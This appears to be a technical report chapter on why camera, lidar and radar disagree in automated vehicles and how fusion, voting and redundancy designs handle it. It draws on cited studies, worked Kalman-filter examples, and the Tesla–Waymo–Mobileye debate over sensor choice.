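The detector found 96% of pure yaw errors (left or right) and 93% of pure roll errors, but just 25% of pure pitch errors. Tilting a lidar up or down shifts the whole scene in much the same way, which leaves little pattern to recognise.

The false alarms are a bigger obstacle to using this on the road. If one car in a thousand had a lidar that was out by 0.5° or more, only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine at these rates. Combining many readings should help, provided the false alarms do not cluster on certain kinds of road. The test also used human labels to remove moving objects from the data, which a car in traffic would have to do itself.

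*Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier monitor that checks in real time only whether a lidar and camera are still calibrated, which takes less computing than calculating a correction. Applying corrections automatically is riskier because a bad one can damage a good calibration. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) therefore tests a module that changes the calibration only when its confidence is high enough. So far the test covers artificial drift, and using the corrections repeatedly while estimating the vehicle's motion gave a negative result.

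A calibration can be wrong even when the sensors agree perfectly. In *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built six identical camera-lidar rigs, machined to about 0.1 mm. Standard calibration placed the lidar an average of 7.6 mm from its true position, and the error differed between units. The calibration had compensated for small errors in the vertical angles of the lidar beams by shifting the lidar's estimated position. Correcting the beam angles cut the position error to 3.0 mm but barely changed the usual measures of agreement.

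An error of a few millimetres does not matter on a road, but engineers who judge a calibration only by how well the laser points line up with the image may never notice a faulty lidar. They need a reference independent of both the lidar and the camera. Lee and colleagues used the known dimensions of the rig and walls whose angles they had measured separately. They also swapped two lidars between rigs and found that each correction was specific to the lidar rather than the rig.

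### Time

If one sensor's clock is 50 ms behind another's, an object approaching at 30 m/s appears in two places 1.5 m apart. A rotating lidar also smears the scene unless the software corrects every point for the car's motion. If the lidar turns ten times a second, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m during each turn, so the last points are measured from a different position than the first.

Sensors with accurate clocks can still disagree because they rarely record at the same instant. Software often pairs each lidar scan with the nearest image in time. With a camera that takes 12 images a second, the nearest image can still be 42 ms away from a given laser point, or 1.25 m of travel at 30 m/s. Network and computer delays add to this gap. *FGSCalib* (2026) reports that on a real rig without hardware triggering, the image and the lidar sweep were a median of 11 ms apart, and at worst 103 ms.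 At 30 m/s, those gaps correspond to 0.3 m and 3.1 m of travel, so a small typical offset does not rule out large errors in some frames.

The remedy is to give every laser point its own timestamp. *CATS-V2V* (2025) does this, and matches each camera image with the points in its view that the lidar recorded closest in time to the image. Hardware can help too. On the rigs that Lee and colleagues built, the sensors share one clock, and a trigger fires the camera as the lidar sweeps through the camera's field of view.

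A timing error shifts objects along their direction of motion relative to the car, in proportion to their relative speed. An engineer can plot the offset against this speed and read the delay from the slope. For example, offsets of 0.5 m at 10 m/s and 1.5 m at 30 m/s both mean a delay of 50 ms. In a bend, a timing error can look like a calibration error, because a 50 ms delay rotates the scene by 1° if the car is turning at 20° per second. However, this rotation changes sign between left and right bends and disappears on a straight road, whereas a bent sensor bracket would rotate the scene by the same angle in all three cases.

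In *AsyncBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) measured how late data affects CMT, a detector that fuses cameras and lidar. They counted objects slower than 0.2 m/s as stationary.

| CMT on nuScenes | NDS, fixed objects | NDS, moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors on time | 69.0 | 47.5 |
| Lidar data 0.5 s old | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| Same, corrected for the car's own motion | 67.5 | 26.8 |
| Same, also corrected for predicted object motion | 67.6 | 43.4 |

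The pattern in the third row can help diagnose a timing fault. Most software already corrects for the car's own motion, so the fault may leave buildings lined up while traffic is out of place. A check that uses only buildings and signs would miss it.

Half a second is a worst case, but CMT without any correction lost several points with lidar data only 50 ms old. It also matters which sensor is late. Over all objects, CMT's score fell from 72.9 to 43.2 with late lidar data, but only to 67.5 with late images. Using the cameras alone gave 44.7, slightly better than combining them with uncorrected late lidar data.

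### Physics

Perfectly aligned sensors can still disagree because they respond to different properties of an object. A laser pulse can pass through a glass bus shelter and return from the wall behind it, while a camera records the frame and the reflections. Black paint returns little laser light, especially at a shallow angle, but may stand out clearly in an image. Metal reflects radar strongly whether or not it is in the vehicle's path, so a manhole cover or an overhead sign can produce an echo like that of a stopped car. Many radar systems therefore give stationary echoes little weight, and may report a stopped car too late as a result.

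Sensors disagree about small objects mostly because their resolutions differ. The beams of a typical 32-beam lidar are about 1.3° apart vertically, which leaves gaps of 0.7 m at a distance of 30 m. A traffic cone 0.7 m tall may therefore return only one line of points at that distance, while a camera whose pixels each cover 0.05° records it about 27 pixels high. Obstructions can also reduce the number of laser points. In an example from Sanitz and colleagues, a distant car behind a fence returned few points, but their detector found it by using camera images as well.

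The mismatch affects one object or surface, while everything around it lines up. It tends to recur whenever a car passes the same shop window. To confirm it, an engineer checks one sensor's raw data where the other sensor reports an object. If the lidar recorded no points there, no change to its detection network will recover the object.

### Interpretation

If the raw data does contain the object, the networks may be at fault. Sanitz and colleagues report that freight containers, for example, often cause false detections in lidar-only systems. The lidar correctly records a large box, but the network mistakes it for a vehicle. When they added camera images, their detector ignored the containers.

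Networks can disagree even on images from the same camera. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested five image detectors on the same scenes of a stop sign and measured their disagreement by the spread of their confidence scores. Fog and low sun affected the detectors most, and results worsened with distance. Bad weather and a partly hidden sign were harder together than either was alone. Most of the scenes were simulated, with recordings from a test vehicle as a qualitative check.

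The study relates these results to stopping distance, which is the right way to judge how much disagreement matters. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a comfortable stop takes 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. Five detectors that disagree about a sign 80 m away may still agree in time for the car to stop, but on a wet road they must agree almost twice as far from the sign as on a dry one.

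Running the same recording through a second network can test for an error of interpretation, because the second network should give a different result from the same data. The test works poorly if both networks share a weakness. The five stop-sign detectors all learned from the same collection of labelled photographs, so they could all fail on a kind of sign that is rare in that collection and still appear to agree.

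### Association

Association is the step that groups detections of the same object, usually by distance. Suppose the software merges a camera detection with a lidar detection if they are less than 1 m apart. If a timing error puts the two detections of a car 1.5 m apart, the software will record the car as two objects. Raising the limit to 2 m solves that, but the software may then merge two pedestrians walking 1.5 m apart into one.

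*Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) shows how delay causes errors in systems that combine a vehicle's data with data from roadside sensors. With a delay of 500 ms, an existing method often produced duplicated or shifted bounding boxes where vehicles were close together. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 5 m in that time, roughly its own length, so its old position can overlap the car behind.

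Duplicate detections of one object typically have the same class, size and speed, and stay a constant distance apart. Merging two objects into one tends to produce a box that is too large or centred on the empty space between them. If each sensor's own list of objects is correct, the fault must lie in matching the lists, although a clock error or a misaligned sensor bracket may be causing the matching to fail.

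This check requires a separate list of detections from each sensor, which networks such as BEVFusion do not produce. An engineer using such a network has to run a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector alongside it to find out what each sensor could have contributed.

### How often a camera and a lidar disagree

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar-only detector (TransFusion-L) on three public data sets and recorded which detector found each hand-labelled object. The data sets contained about 0.4 million such objects: 187,544 in nuScenes, about 191,000 in Waymo's and about 19,000 in KITTI. nuScenes contains no badly synchronised scenes, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the results there should mostly reflect physics and interpretation.

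| nuScenes objects | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 8.6% | 22.4% | 37.8% | 31.2% |
| Truck | 2.9% | 24.2% | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| Car | 5.3% | 19.6% | 52.1% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrian | 13.7% | 20.8% | 28.4% | 37.1% |
| Bicycle | 14.2% | 18.5% | 21.3% | 46.0% |
| Traffic cone | 16.8% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 38.7% |
| Up to 10 m away | 10.4% | 13.5% | 70.9% | 5.2% |
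| 10 to 30 m | 11.3% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 7.7% | 26.9% | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 3.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 58.3% |

The two detectors often disagree. Of the objects that at least one of them found, 45% were found by only one. A rule that required both to agree would discard those objects.

The detectors also miss the same objects more often than would be expected by chance. The camera detector found 46.4% of objects and the lidar detector 60.2%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 21% of objects. Both missed 31%. Distance explains some of this excess, but some remains within each distance band. Beyond 50 m, for example, both detectors missed 58% of objects, compared with the 48% expected if their misses were independent.

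Cao and colleagues stress that the camera has an advantage with small objects, and cones were almost six times as likely as trucks to be found by the camera alone. The cone is also the only class in the table for which the camera does better than lidar. Lidar-only detections are twice as common as camera-only ones even at 10 to 30 m, so the peak in camera-only detections at that range is limited support for the paper's claim that lidar does not dominate the near field. The lidar detector's lead was 7 percentage points in front of the car and 20 behind it, perhaps because the rear camera has a wider lens.

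They then trained a model to predict which detector would find an object. For objects within 10 m, the most important factor was the number of laser points; at 10 to 30 m, it was the object's class; at 30 to 50 m, its volume; and beyond 50 m, distance itself. Being both far away and sparsely covered by laser points is worse than the two effects added together, so their decision table uses combinations of conditions.

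| Condition | Which to trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 laser points; cone or pedestrian | Camera | 54–67% |
| Over 50 m away; fewer than 5 points | Neither (low confidence) | 91% |
| Over 50 m away; 5 to 20 points; large object | Lidar | 58% |
| Under 30 m away; at least 50 points; car | Both | 89% |

Confidence here is the share of objects meeting a rule's condition that also had the stated outcome. The camera rule's confidence is 54%, not much better than a coin toss, and Cao and colleagues recommend using it as a soft preference rather than a hard rule.

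For use in a car, the findings were converted into a map that gives each patch of ground around the vehicle a camera score and a lidar score, based on distance, direction and the density of laser points. A small added layer uses these scores to weight the two sensors before fusion. The method was tried in four existing detectors.

| Fusion detector | mAP before | mAP after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
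| TransFusion | 67.5 | 68.8 | +1.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 69.6 | +1.1 |
| FUTR3D | 67.3 | 67.7 | +0.4 |
| GAFusion | 72.1 | 72.2 | +0.1 (not significant) |

The gains are modest, and part of them comes from the extra training. In BEVFusion, the same training without the map gave +0.3, which leaves 0.8 for the map. A map of random values made the detector slightly worse, so the map's content matters. The other three detectors had no such control. GAFusion probably had little to gain because it already adapts its weighting to the scene.

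The percentages depend on this pair of detectors as much as on the sensors. With an older camera detector, the share of pedestrians found only by the camera was 6.4% instead of 13.7%. The ratio of this share for pedestrians to that for cars is much more stable, at about 2.5 for all three camera detectors tested, and the share is also higher for pedestrians in the Waymo and KITTI data. The findings on distance and on combined factors come only from nuScenes. The analysis excludes weather and lighting because the data sets record them per scene, not per object.

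The definition of a miss is also stricter for small objects. A detection counted only if its box and the marked box, viewed from above, overlapped by more than 30% of the area they covered together. A pedestrian's box 0.7 m across fails with a position error of 0.4 m, whereas a car's box 4.6 m long can be almost 2.5 m out lengthwise and still pass. Both detectors probably found some of the pedestrians and cones recorded as missed by both, but placed them slightly out of position.

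The most serious limit on using the decision table is that the study included only real objects, so it counted missed detections but not false ones. On the road, if the camera detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, that detection will also have fewer than five laser points, and under the first rule the car would trust the camera.

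## Deciding which sensor to believe

When a camera detector reports a pedestrian and a lidar detector does not, the car has a fraction of a second to brake or carry on. Engineers settle much of the outcome years earlier, when they choose the stage at which to combine data from the two sensors. That choice also determines whether anyone can find the conflict in the logs afterwards.

### Where the data meet

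Suppose a dark, unlit car is stopped in the lane 40 m ahead. Only three laser pulses return from it, and the camera image shows just a faint outline.

Raw-data fusion attaches the laser distances to the matching camera pixels and runs a single detector on the result. Three laser points and a faint outline in the image may together be enough to detect an object, even if neither would be enough alone. But the log will never contain a disagreement between the sensors, because only one detector produces a result.

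Feature fusion merges the data a step later. One part of the network turns each sensor's data into features, which are learned numerical summaries of each patch of the scene, and another part combines them, as in BEVFusion. Weak evidence still counts, but how much each sensor counts at each spot depends on learned weights. Cao and colleagues object that nobody can query those weights before the car goes on the road. They made their map of camera and lidar scores partly to address this, since an engineer can look up and challenge the scores for any patch of ground.

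Object-list fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and then merges the lists. If the camera's list contains the dark car and the lidar's does not, the conflict is explicit and the software can log it. But each detector has already discarded whatever fell below its threshold. If the camera detector gives the outline a confidence of 0.25 but needs 0.3, and the lidar detector ignores clusters of three points, neither list contains the dark car, so the software finds no conflict and the automated vehicle keeps its speed.

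In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector alone had an mAP of 65.5. Merging finished detections gave 66.7, while four feature-fusion networks reached between 67.3 and 72.1 before any changes. The networks also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the fusion stage alone, but it helps explain why developers accept feature fusion even though it is harder to inspect.

Training one network on all the sensors has a less obvious weakness, according to *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz. They head Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their toy problem has three sensors, each independently wrong with a small probability ε. Two, standing for radar and lidar, are easy to learn from. The network can get an answer from the third, standing for the camera, only if it learns to multiply three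 inputs together.

If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error is about 3ε². A single network trained on all the sensors first learns the two easy ones. When these disagree, which happens in about 2ε of cases, it can only guess, so its error is ε. Only those rare cases train it to use the hard sensor, so under the theorem the delay is about 1/ε times the time needed to learn that sensor alone, or a thousand times for an error of one in 1,000. Engineers can probably avoid much of this delay by training each sensor's part of the network separately before joining the parts. The theorem assumes that the sensors fail independently.

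### Weighing a measurement against a prediction

Software that combines positions from several sources often uses a Kalman filter. The filter keeps an estimate and its standard deviation, and predicts both for the time of the next measurement. It then corrects the estimate, giving more weight to the prediction or the measurement, whichever is more certain. Before correcting the estimate, it can test whether the measurement is plausible.

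Suppose the filter predicts a cyclist's lateral position to be 0.00 m, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. A new camera measurement gives 0.80 m, with a standard deviation of 0.30 m.

1. The difference is 0.80 m.
2. Its expected variance is 0.10² + 0.30² = 0.10 m².
3. The squared normalised difference is 0.80² / 0.10 = 6.4.

If both standard deviations are right and the errors follow a bell curve, this number stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases and below 6.63 in 99%. A filter therefore rejects the measurement at the 95% threshold but accepts it at the 99% threshold, and neither threshold is the correct one. The 95% threshold also discards one good measurement in 20, or one every two seconds at ten measurements a second.

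If the filter accepts the measurement, the measurement gets a weight of 0.10² / 0.10 = 0.1, and the estimate moves 0.08 m. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.10 to 0.095 m even though the measurement contradicts it, because the filter calculates the new standard deviation only from the stated uncertainties, not from how well the values agree.

Rejecting the measurement is also risky, because the cyclist may really have swerved. If the prediction's variance grows by 0.001 m² between updates, that is enough to return the standard deviation to 0.10 m after each correction. While the filter rejects measurements, the variance keeps growing and the test accepts larger deviations. It would still take 67 rejections in a row, almost seven seconds, before a measurement at 0.80 m passed the 95% test. Trackers therefore usually start a second track when rejected detections keep appearing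 in the same place.

A slowly growing bias is harder to detect. In an example without random noise, the cyclist stays at 0.00 m while the camera's error grows by 1 cm with every update, perhaps because a bracket is slipping.

| Time | Camera error | Error in the estimate | Test value (limit 3.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.10 m | 0.04 m | 0.04 |
| 5 s | 0.50 m | 0.41 m | 0.10 |
| 10 s | 1.00 m | 0.91 m | 0.10 |

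The test compares each measurement with a prediction that earlier measurements have already shifted away from the true position, so the difference never exceeds 0.10 m. If a healthy sensor with the same stated accuracy then reports the cyclist at 0.00 m, its test value is 8.3, and the filter rejects the correct measurement. If the healthy sensor had been reporting from the start, the estimate would have settled roughly midway between the two sensors' measurements, and both sensors' test values would have approached the limit at about the same time.

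Averaging the differences helps a little. Over those ten seconds they average 0.09 m, whereas chance alone would typically give about 0.03 m. A test on the average would therefore raise suspicion, but only once the estimate was almost a metre off. If the error grew by 1 mm per update, it would take about 14 minutes to stand out as clearly, and by then it would exceed 8 m. Catching slow drift in time requires an independent reference, such as a second sensor that the software compares directly with the first.

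### Letting the sensors vote

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, the software can count the sensors' votes instead. The table assumes that each sensor misses one in 1,000 pedestrians and reports an obstacle in one in 1,000 empty scenes, and that all these errors are independent.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed, per million | False braking, per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
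| Two sensors, either is enough | 1 | 2,000 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2,000 | 1 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 3 | 3 |

Braking when either sensor reports an object reduces misses but doubles false braking, which can get a car hit from behind. Requiring both sensors to report the object reduces false braking but increases misses. On the nuScenes objects from the previous section, the "either" rule would have missed 31.2% and the "both" rule 62.2%. A car could use different rules for different responses, easing off the throttle when one sensor reports an object and braking hard only when both do.

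Requiring two out of three looks like the best of both, and carmakers use it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system and explain why voting is attractive for testing as well as for driving. Their example has a camera, a lidar and a radar that fail to detect a pedestrian in time in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 test encounters. Because a sensor with no recorded misses may still miss one tomorrow, they estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (tests + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails if at least two sensors fail, with a probability of

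p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Showing the same figure by testing the finished car would take about 100,000 successful stops without a failure.

Using independent channels saves more trials when the permitted failure rate is lower. For a vehicle stopped partly in the lane, Werling and colleagues derive an illustrative limit of one failure in two million encounters. The complete car would need about two million trials without a failure, and a car in real traffic meets such a vehicle once in 50 hours of driving. With three independent channels, each channel would need about 2,450 trials without a failure.

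### When sensors fail together

All of this arithmetic assumes that the sensors fail independently, so it leaves out common-cause failures, in which one condition makes several sensors fail together. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a pedestrian stands mostly behind a van, and two of BMW's three sensors miss them for that reason. The vote's failure probability then rises about tenfold, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The 1,000 test encounters would probably not include any such case.

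As the previous section showed, the nuScenes detectors missed more of the same objects than they would have if they had failed independently. Distance explains only part of this excess, and the table shows how much remains among objects at similar distances.

| Distance | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
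| 10 to 30 m | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

Here 0 means that the two detectors' misses are unrelated, and 1 means that they always miss the same objects. The excess shrinks at close range, but even within 10 m the number of objects missed by both detectors was 1.8 times what it would be if their misses were independent. Likely reasons are that some objects are hidden behind others and that the matching rule is strict for small objects.

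A correlation of 0.16 between two sensors' misses is small, but its effect grows as misses become rarer. If each sensor misses one object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss one object in a million. With a correlation of 0.16, both will miss about one in 6,200. Keeping joint misses within twice the independent rate would require a correlation below about 0.001. Nobody knows whether a correlation measured on ordinary benchmark misses carries over to failures this rare.

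Training networks separately does not make their errors independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting values. Even the most diverse networks had errors that correlated at close to 0.60. Penalising shared mistakes during training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different toy "sensors", which were flat projections of 3D digits from different sides, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the reduction in testing that independent errors would allow.

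These experiments used handwritten characters and small pictures, not traffic scenes. Real cameras and lidars differ far more than two projections of the same digit, and the 0.16 within 10 m is indeed much lower than 0.60. But the experiments give reason to measure independence rather than assume it. BMW's method addresses the risk by training the camera, lidar and radar channels on separate data sets and by modelling the conditions they share. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so treating the two distances as unrelated underestimates the danger.

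### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* is the best-known argument for keeping sensors separate. Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each has to detect everything and build a full model of its surroundings. Mobileye contrasts this with the common arrangement in which each sensor supplies part of a single model, so losing one leaves a gap. The combined car relies mainly on the camera system, and the radar-lidar system adds safety.

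The main advantage of keeping the sensor channels separate is that validation takes less testing. Mobileye estimates that a conventional fused system needs hundreds of millions of hours of testing, repeated after every software update, while each separate channel needs tens of thousands. According to the calculation published by MacSurfer, if each channel makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two together should make one no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion hours.

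Multiplying hours by hours does not give hours. How often two independent failures coincide also depends on how long each one lasts. Mobileye's figure of a billion hours is cautious on this point. It is right if each failure lasts about half an hour, but if each lasts one second, the correct figure is more than a trillion hours.

Shared causes matter far more, as the article also warns. If only 1% of each channel's errors come from conditions that make the other channel fail too, both fail together once in three million hours, about 300 times as often as Mobileye's figure. For joint failures to be as rare as one in a billion hours, fewer than about one in 30,000 of each channel's errors can be shared. Testing each channel on its own cannot measure that share, because the two channels never face the same moment of traffic. Testing them side by side would measure it, but showing that joint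 errors are rarer than one in a billion hours would take billions of hours of driving, which separate validation was supposed to avoid.

Mobileye says that dividing the system by type of sensor "increases" independence, which is surely true, but it then calculates the probability of a miss by multiplying the two channels' probabilities, which assumes they are fully independent. Separate channels are still useful without the billion-hour claim, because the car can keep driving if one fails, and the log shows what each channel reported whenever they disagree.

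### Choosing between channels

Two complete channels will sometimes disagree on questions that have no yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is. A third system may not settle the matter, because all three may place the lane differently and leave no majority. In Mobileye's later Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme, the Primary and the Fallback each predict the lane, and the Guardian only checks. If the Primary's lane passes the Guardian's check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the Fallback's lane.

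A single error cannot cause a failure. If the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it and the car uses the Fallback. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good lane, the car uses the Fallback, which is still right. The scheme fails only when at least two of the three are wrong. If their errors are independent and each has error rate ε, the probability of failure is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. Mobileye describes the vote as a special case of the scheme, with the camera as Primary, the radar as Guardian and the lidar as Fallback.

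Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state the independence assumption in their theorem. The assumption looks doubtful for lane detection wherever all three systems rely on painted markings. If roadworks crews leave old markings next to new ones, the Primary may follow the old line and the Guardian may accept its output.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, combines the two approaches. A "comfort channel" fuses all the sensors and normally drives the car. Separately, the camera, lidar and radar channels each calculate whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two of them find a violation, the car switches to a fallback trajectory. This design uses the accuracy of fusion for ordinary driving and bases the emergency decision on simple checks that engineers can test one at a time. It seems the most defensible of the designs described here, at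 least for a narrow operational design domain (ODD).

Perception channels can also differ in method. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the main channel uses learned models and a simpler rule-based channel is the backup. This protects against weaknesses that all neural networks share, but not against a blocked sensor that supplies both channels.

The outcome of a vote can also depend on what the channels vote on. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, describe a scene in which two of three channels detect a child crossing the street but only one plans to stop. The car would stop if the channels voted on objects but continue if they voted on plans. In other scenes the channels disagree harmlessly, as when one steers left around an obstacle and another steers right. Both paths are safe, although the average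 of the two is not.

Fu and colleagues, from the chipmaker NXP and two Dutch research institutions, then tested whether a weaker system can be right when a stronger one is wrong. They ran three driving systems (Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot) through 11 simulated scenes at a crossroads in clear weather. A script drove the car so that every system met the same traffic.

The systems made 42 errors in total. Apollo missed two objects, Autoware.Auto four and openpilot 17. Yet in one scene Apollo detected a fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto, which is designed for parking, detected the cyclist on reaching the crossroads. In another scene, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle ahead, which could have led to sudden braking, while Autoware.Auto estimated it correctly.

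The opportunity exists, but the experiment does not show that a car could use it. Fu and colleagues knew which system to believe because the simulator held the true position of every road user. Their proposed arbiter would check each channel's planned path against every channel's list of objects, which means nine checks for three channels, but they had not yet tested it. One channel that reported many nonexistent obstacles could make the arbiter reject every path. The three systems also differed in purpose, software and sensors, so the results cannot separate the benefit of different sensors from that of different code.

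An arbiter must also decide when to switch between channels. A channel's false alarm often clears within a few frames, so *The Safety Shell* (2023) delays the switch to allow for this. The delay reduces sudden stops, but if the alarm is real, the vehicle loses braking distance while the arbiter waits. The arbiter therefore needs to base the delay on how much time is left to act safely, rather than use a fixed delay.

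### The camera-only dispute

Tesla avoids having to choose between types of sensor by using only cameras. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. In an August 2025 post, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe through "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving and I have the DMs* (2025) quotes the post and disputes the argument.

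Musk has a point about badly combined sensors. In the tests described under "Why sensors disagree", badly misaligned or very late data made two fusion networks perform worse than with a single sensor. A coarse radar that cannot tell a bridge from a stopped car could plausibly degrade performance in a similar way. Even Electrek accepts that poor fusion adds noise.

The same tests count against the general claim, because BEVFusion did far better with two correctly aligned sensors than with lidar alone. Removing the lidar would remove the disagreement but would not correct the camera's mistakes. In the nuScenes data, the lidar detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed. Tesla's own networks may miss far fewer objects, but when they miss one, the car has no second type of sensor that could detect it.

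Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, replies that fusion does not mean choosing one sensor, since combining several noisy measurements gives a better estimate than any one of them. This is correct for ordinary noise. In the Kalman example, the standard deviation fell from 0.10 to 0.095 m. But Husain does not answer Musk's question about cases in which one sensor is plainly wrong. In those cases, a car needs the tests and votes described above.

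Musk has also taken a narrower position in private. In 2021 he wrote, according to messages that Electrek published, that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed. Waymo's cars now carry six high-definition radars.

Tesla also argues that people drive with their eyes. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, described self-driving in January 2026 as an AI problem rather than a sensor problem, according to Cryptopolitan's *Waymo rejects Tesla's cameras-only approach, pushes for higher safety standards* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo answered that the standard should be higher than human driving.

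In a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepted that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or for driver assistance. But Dolgov argued that with weak sensing the safety curve "flattens out way too early" to reach strongly superhuman driving. Dolgov's examples included a dust storm in Phoenix, in which lidar picked out a pedestrian while the camera image showed almost nothing, and a car that caught a tree branch on its sensors and used the remaining ones to drive back to the depot. These examples show that cameras alone fail in some situations, but not where the curve flattens or whether better software could move that point.

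Dolgov also said that Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other", because the software merges their data into one view. Waymo and Mobileye agree on using several kinds of sensor but disagree on whether to process their data separately. Mobileye also says the price of lidar holds back Waymo's approach, while Dolgov warns against assuming that today's prices will last, since each of Waymo's six hardware generations has been much cheaper than the last.

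Waymo has a better driving record than Tesla, but the two fleets differ in maps, software, speeds and operating areas as well as sensors, so the records don't isolate the effect of the sensors. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over its 220 million driverless miles. Electrek puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with safety monitors on board, though human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, which biases that comparison against Tesla. Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without anyone supervising, which is too little to measure the rate of severe crashes. Even with none in that distance, the true rate could be as high as one in 127,000 miles.

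Two US inquiries are relevant to parts of the question. One covers Tesla crashes in poor visibility (see "Rain, fog, glare, smoke and dirt") and the other, now closed, covers unexpected braking (see "Checking that a change worked"). Neither compares the same car with and without lidar.

A paired test would show whether adding other sensors to cameras reduces errors overall. A developer with all the sensors could train two versions of its software with equal care, one using cameras alone and the other using every sensor, and run both on the same recorded encounters. An independent reference would be used to determine which version was right when they differed. Musk argues that extra sensors cause errors as well as prevent them, so the test would have to count false braking as well as missed hazards. It would also have to include night, glare and dirty lenses in realistic proportions.

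Such a test needs far less driving than a comparison of crash rates, because only the encounters in which the two versions perform differently affect the result. If the extra sensors prevented a failure in three encounters in 10,000 and caused one in another, roughly 70,000 encounters would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo drives enough to collect that many and could publish the result. Tesla could run the same test by fitting lidar and radar to a small fleet. It would have to train the fused version properly, since a poorly trained one would perform worse for the reasons Musk gives.

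## Rain, fog, glare, smoke and dirt

Fog can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time, and voting between them then helps very little. A car in fog has to estimate how far it can still detect things and drive no faster than that distance allows. Two US cases from 2026 concern cars that apparently did not react to poor visibility in time. One involves Teslas in glare, fog and dust, and the other involves a Zoox robotaxi in smoke.

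### What happens to light and radio waves

Fog droplets are around a hundredth of a millimetre across and scatter light in all directions. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance, V, over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. The share left after a distance d is about e^(−3d/V). With a visibility of 100 m, 22% of the light from a car 50 m away reaches the camera directly. The fog also scatters daylight and light from the automated car's headlights into the lens, which turns the image grey.

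A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so only 5% of it survives the trip to the same car and back. Its echo also weakens with the square of the distance in any weather. Suppose a lidar can just detect a dark coat at 150 m in clear air. In fog, its range R is the distance at which the echo is equally weak:

R · e^(3R/V) = 150 m.

| Visibility | Lidar range for the dark coat |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 108 m |
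| 200 m | 60 m |
| 100 m | 42 m |
| 50 m | 28 m |

These figures are optimistic, because the formula leaves out the light that droplets scatter back to the receiver. That light can hide a weak echo or produce false points close to the car.

Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. Even thick fog weakens an echo from 100 m away by only about a tenth.

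Raindrops are close enough in size to the radar's wavelength that radar loses most of its advantage over lidar in rain. In heavy rain of 25 mm an hour, a radar echo and a laser pulse from 100 m away both lose very roughly 40% of their strength. Because radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, this loss shortens a radar range of 100 m only to about 90 m. Most of the trouble with rain comes from water on and around the car, such as drops on the windscreen, a film over the lidar's window or the radar's cover, and the spray behind a lorry.

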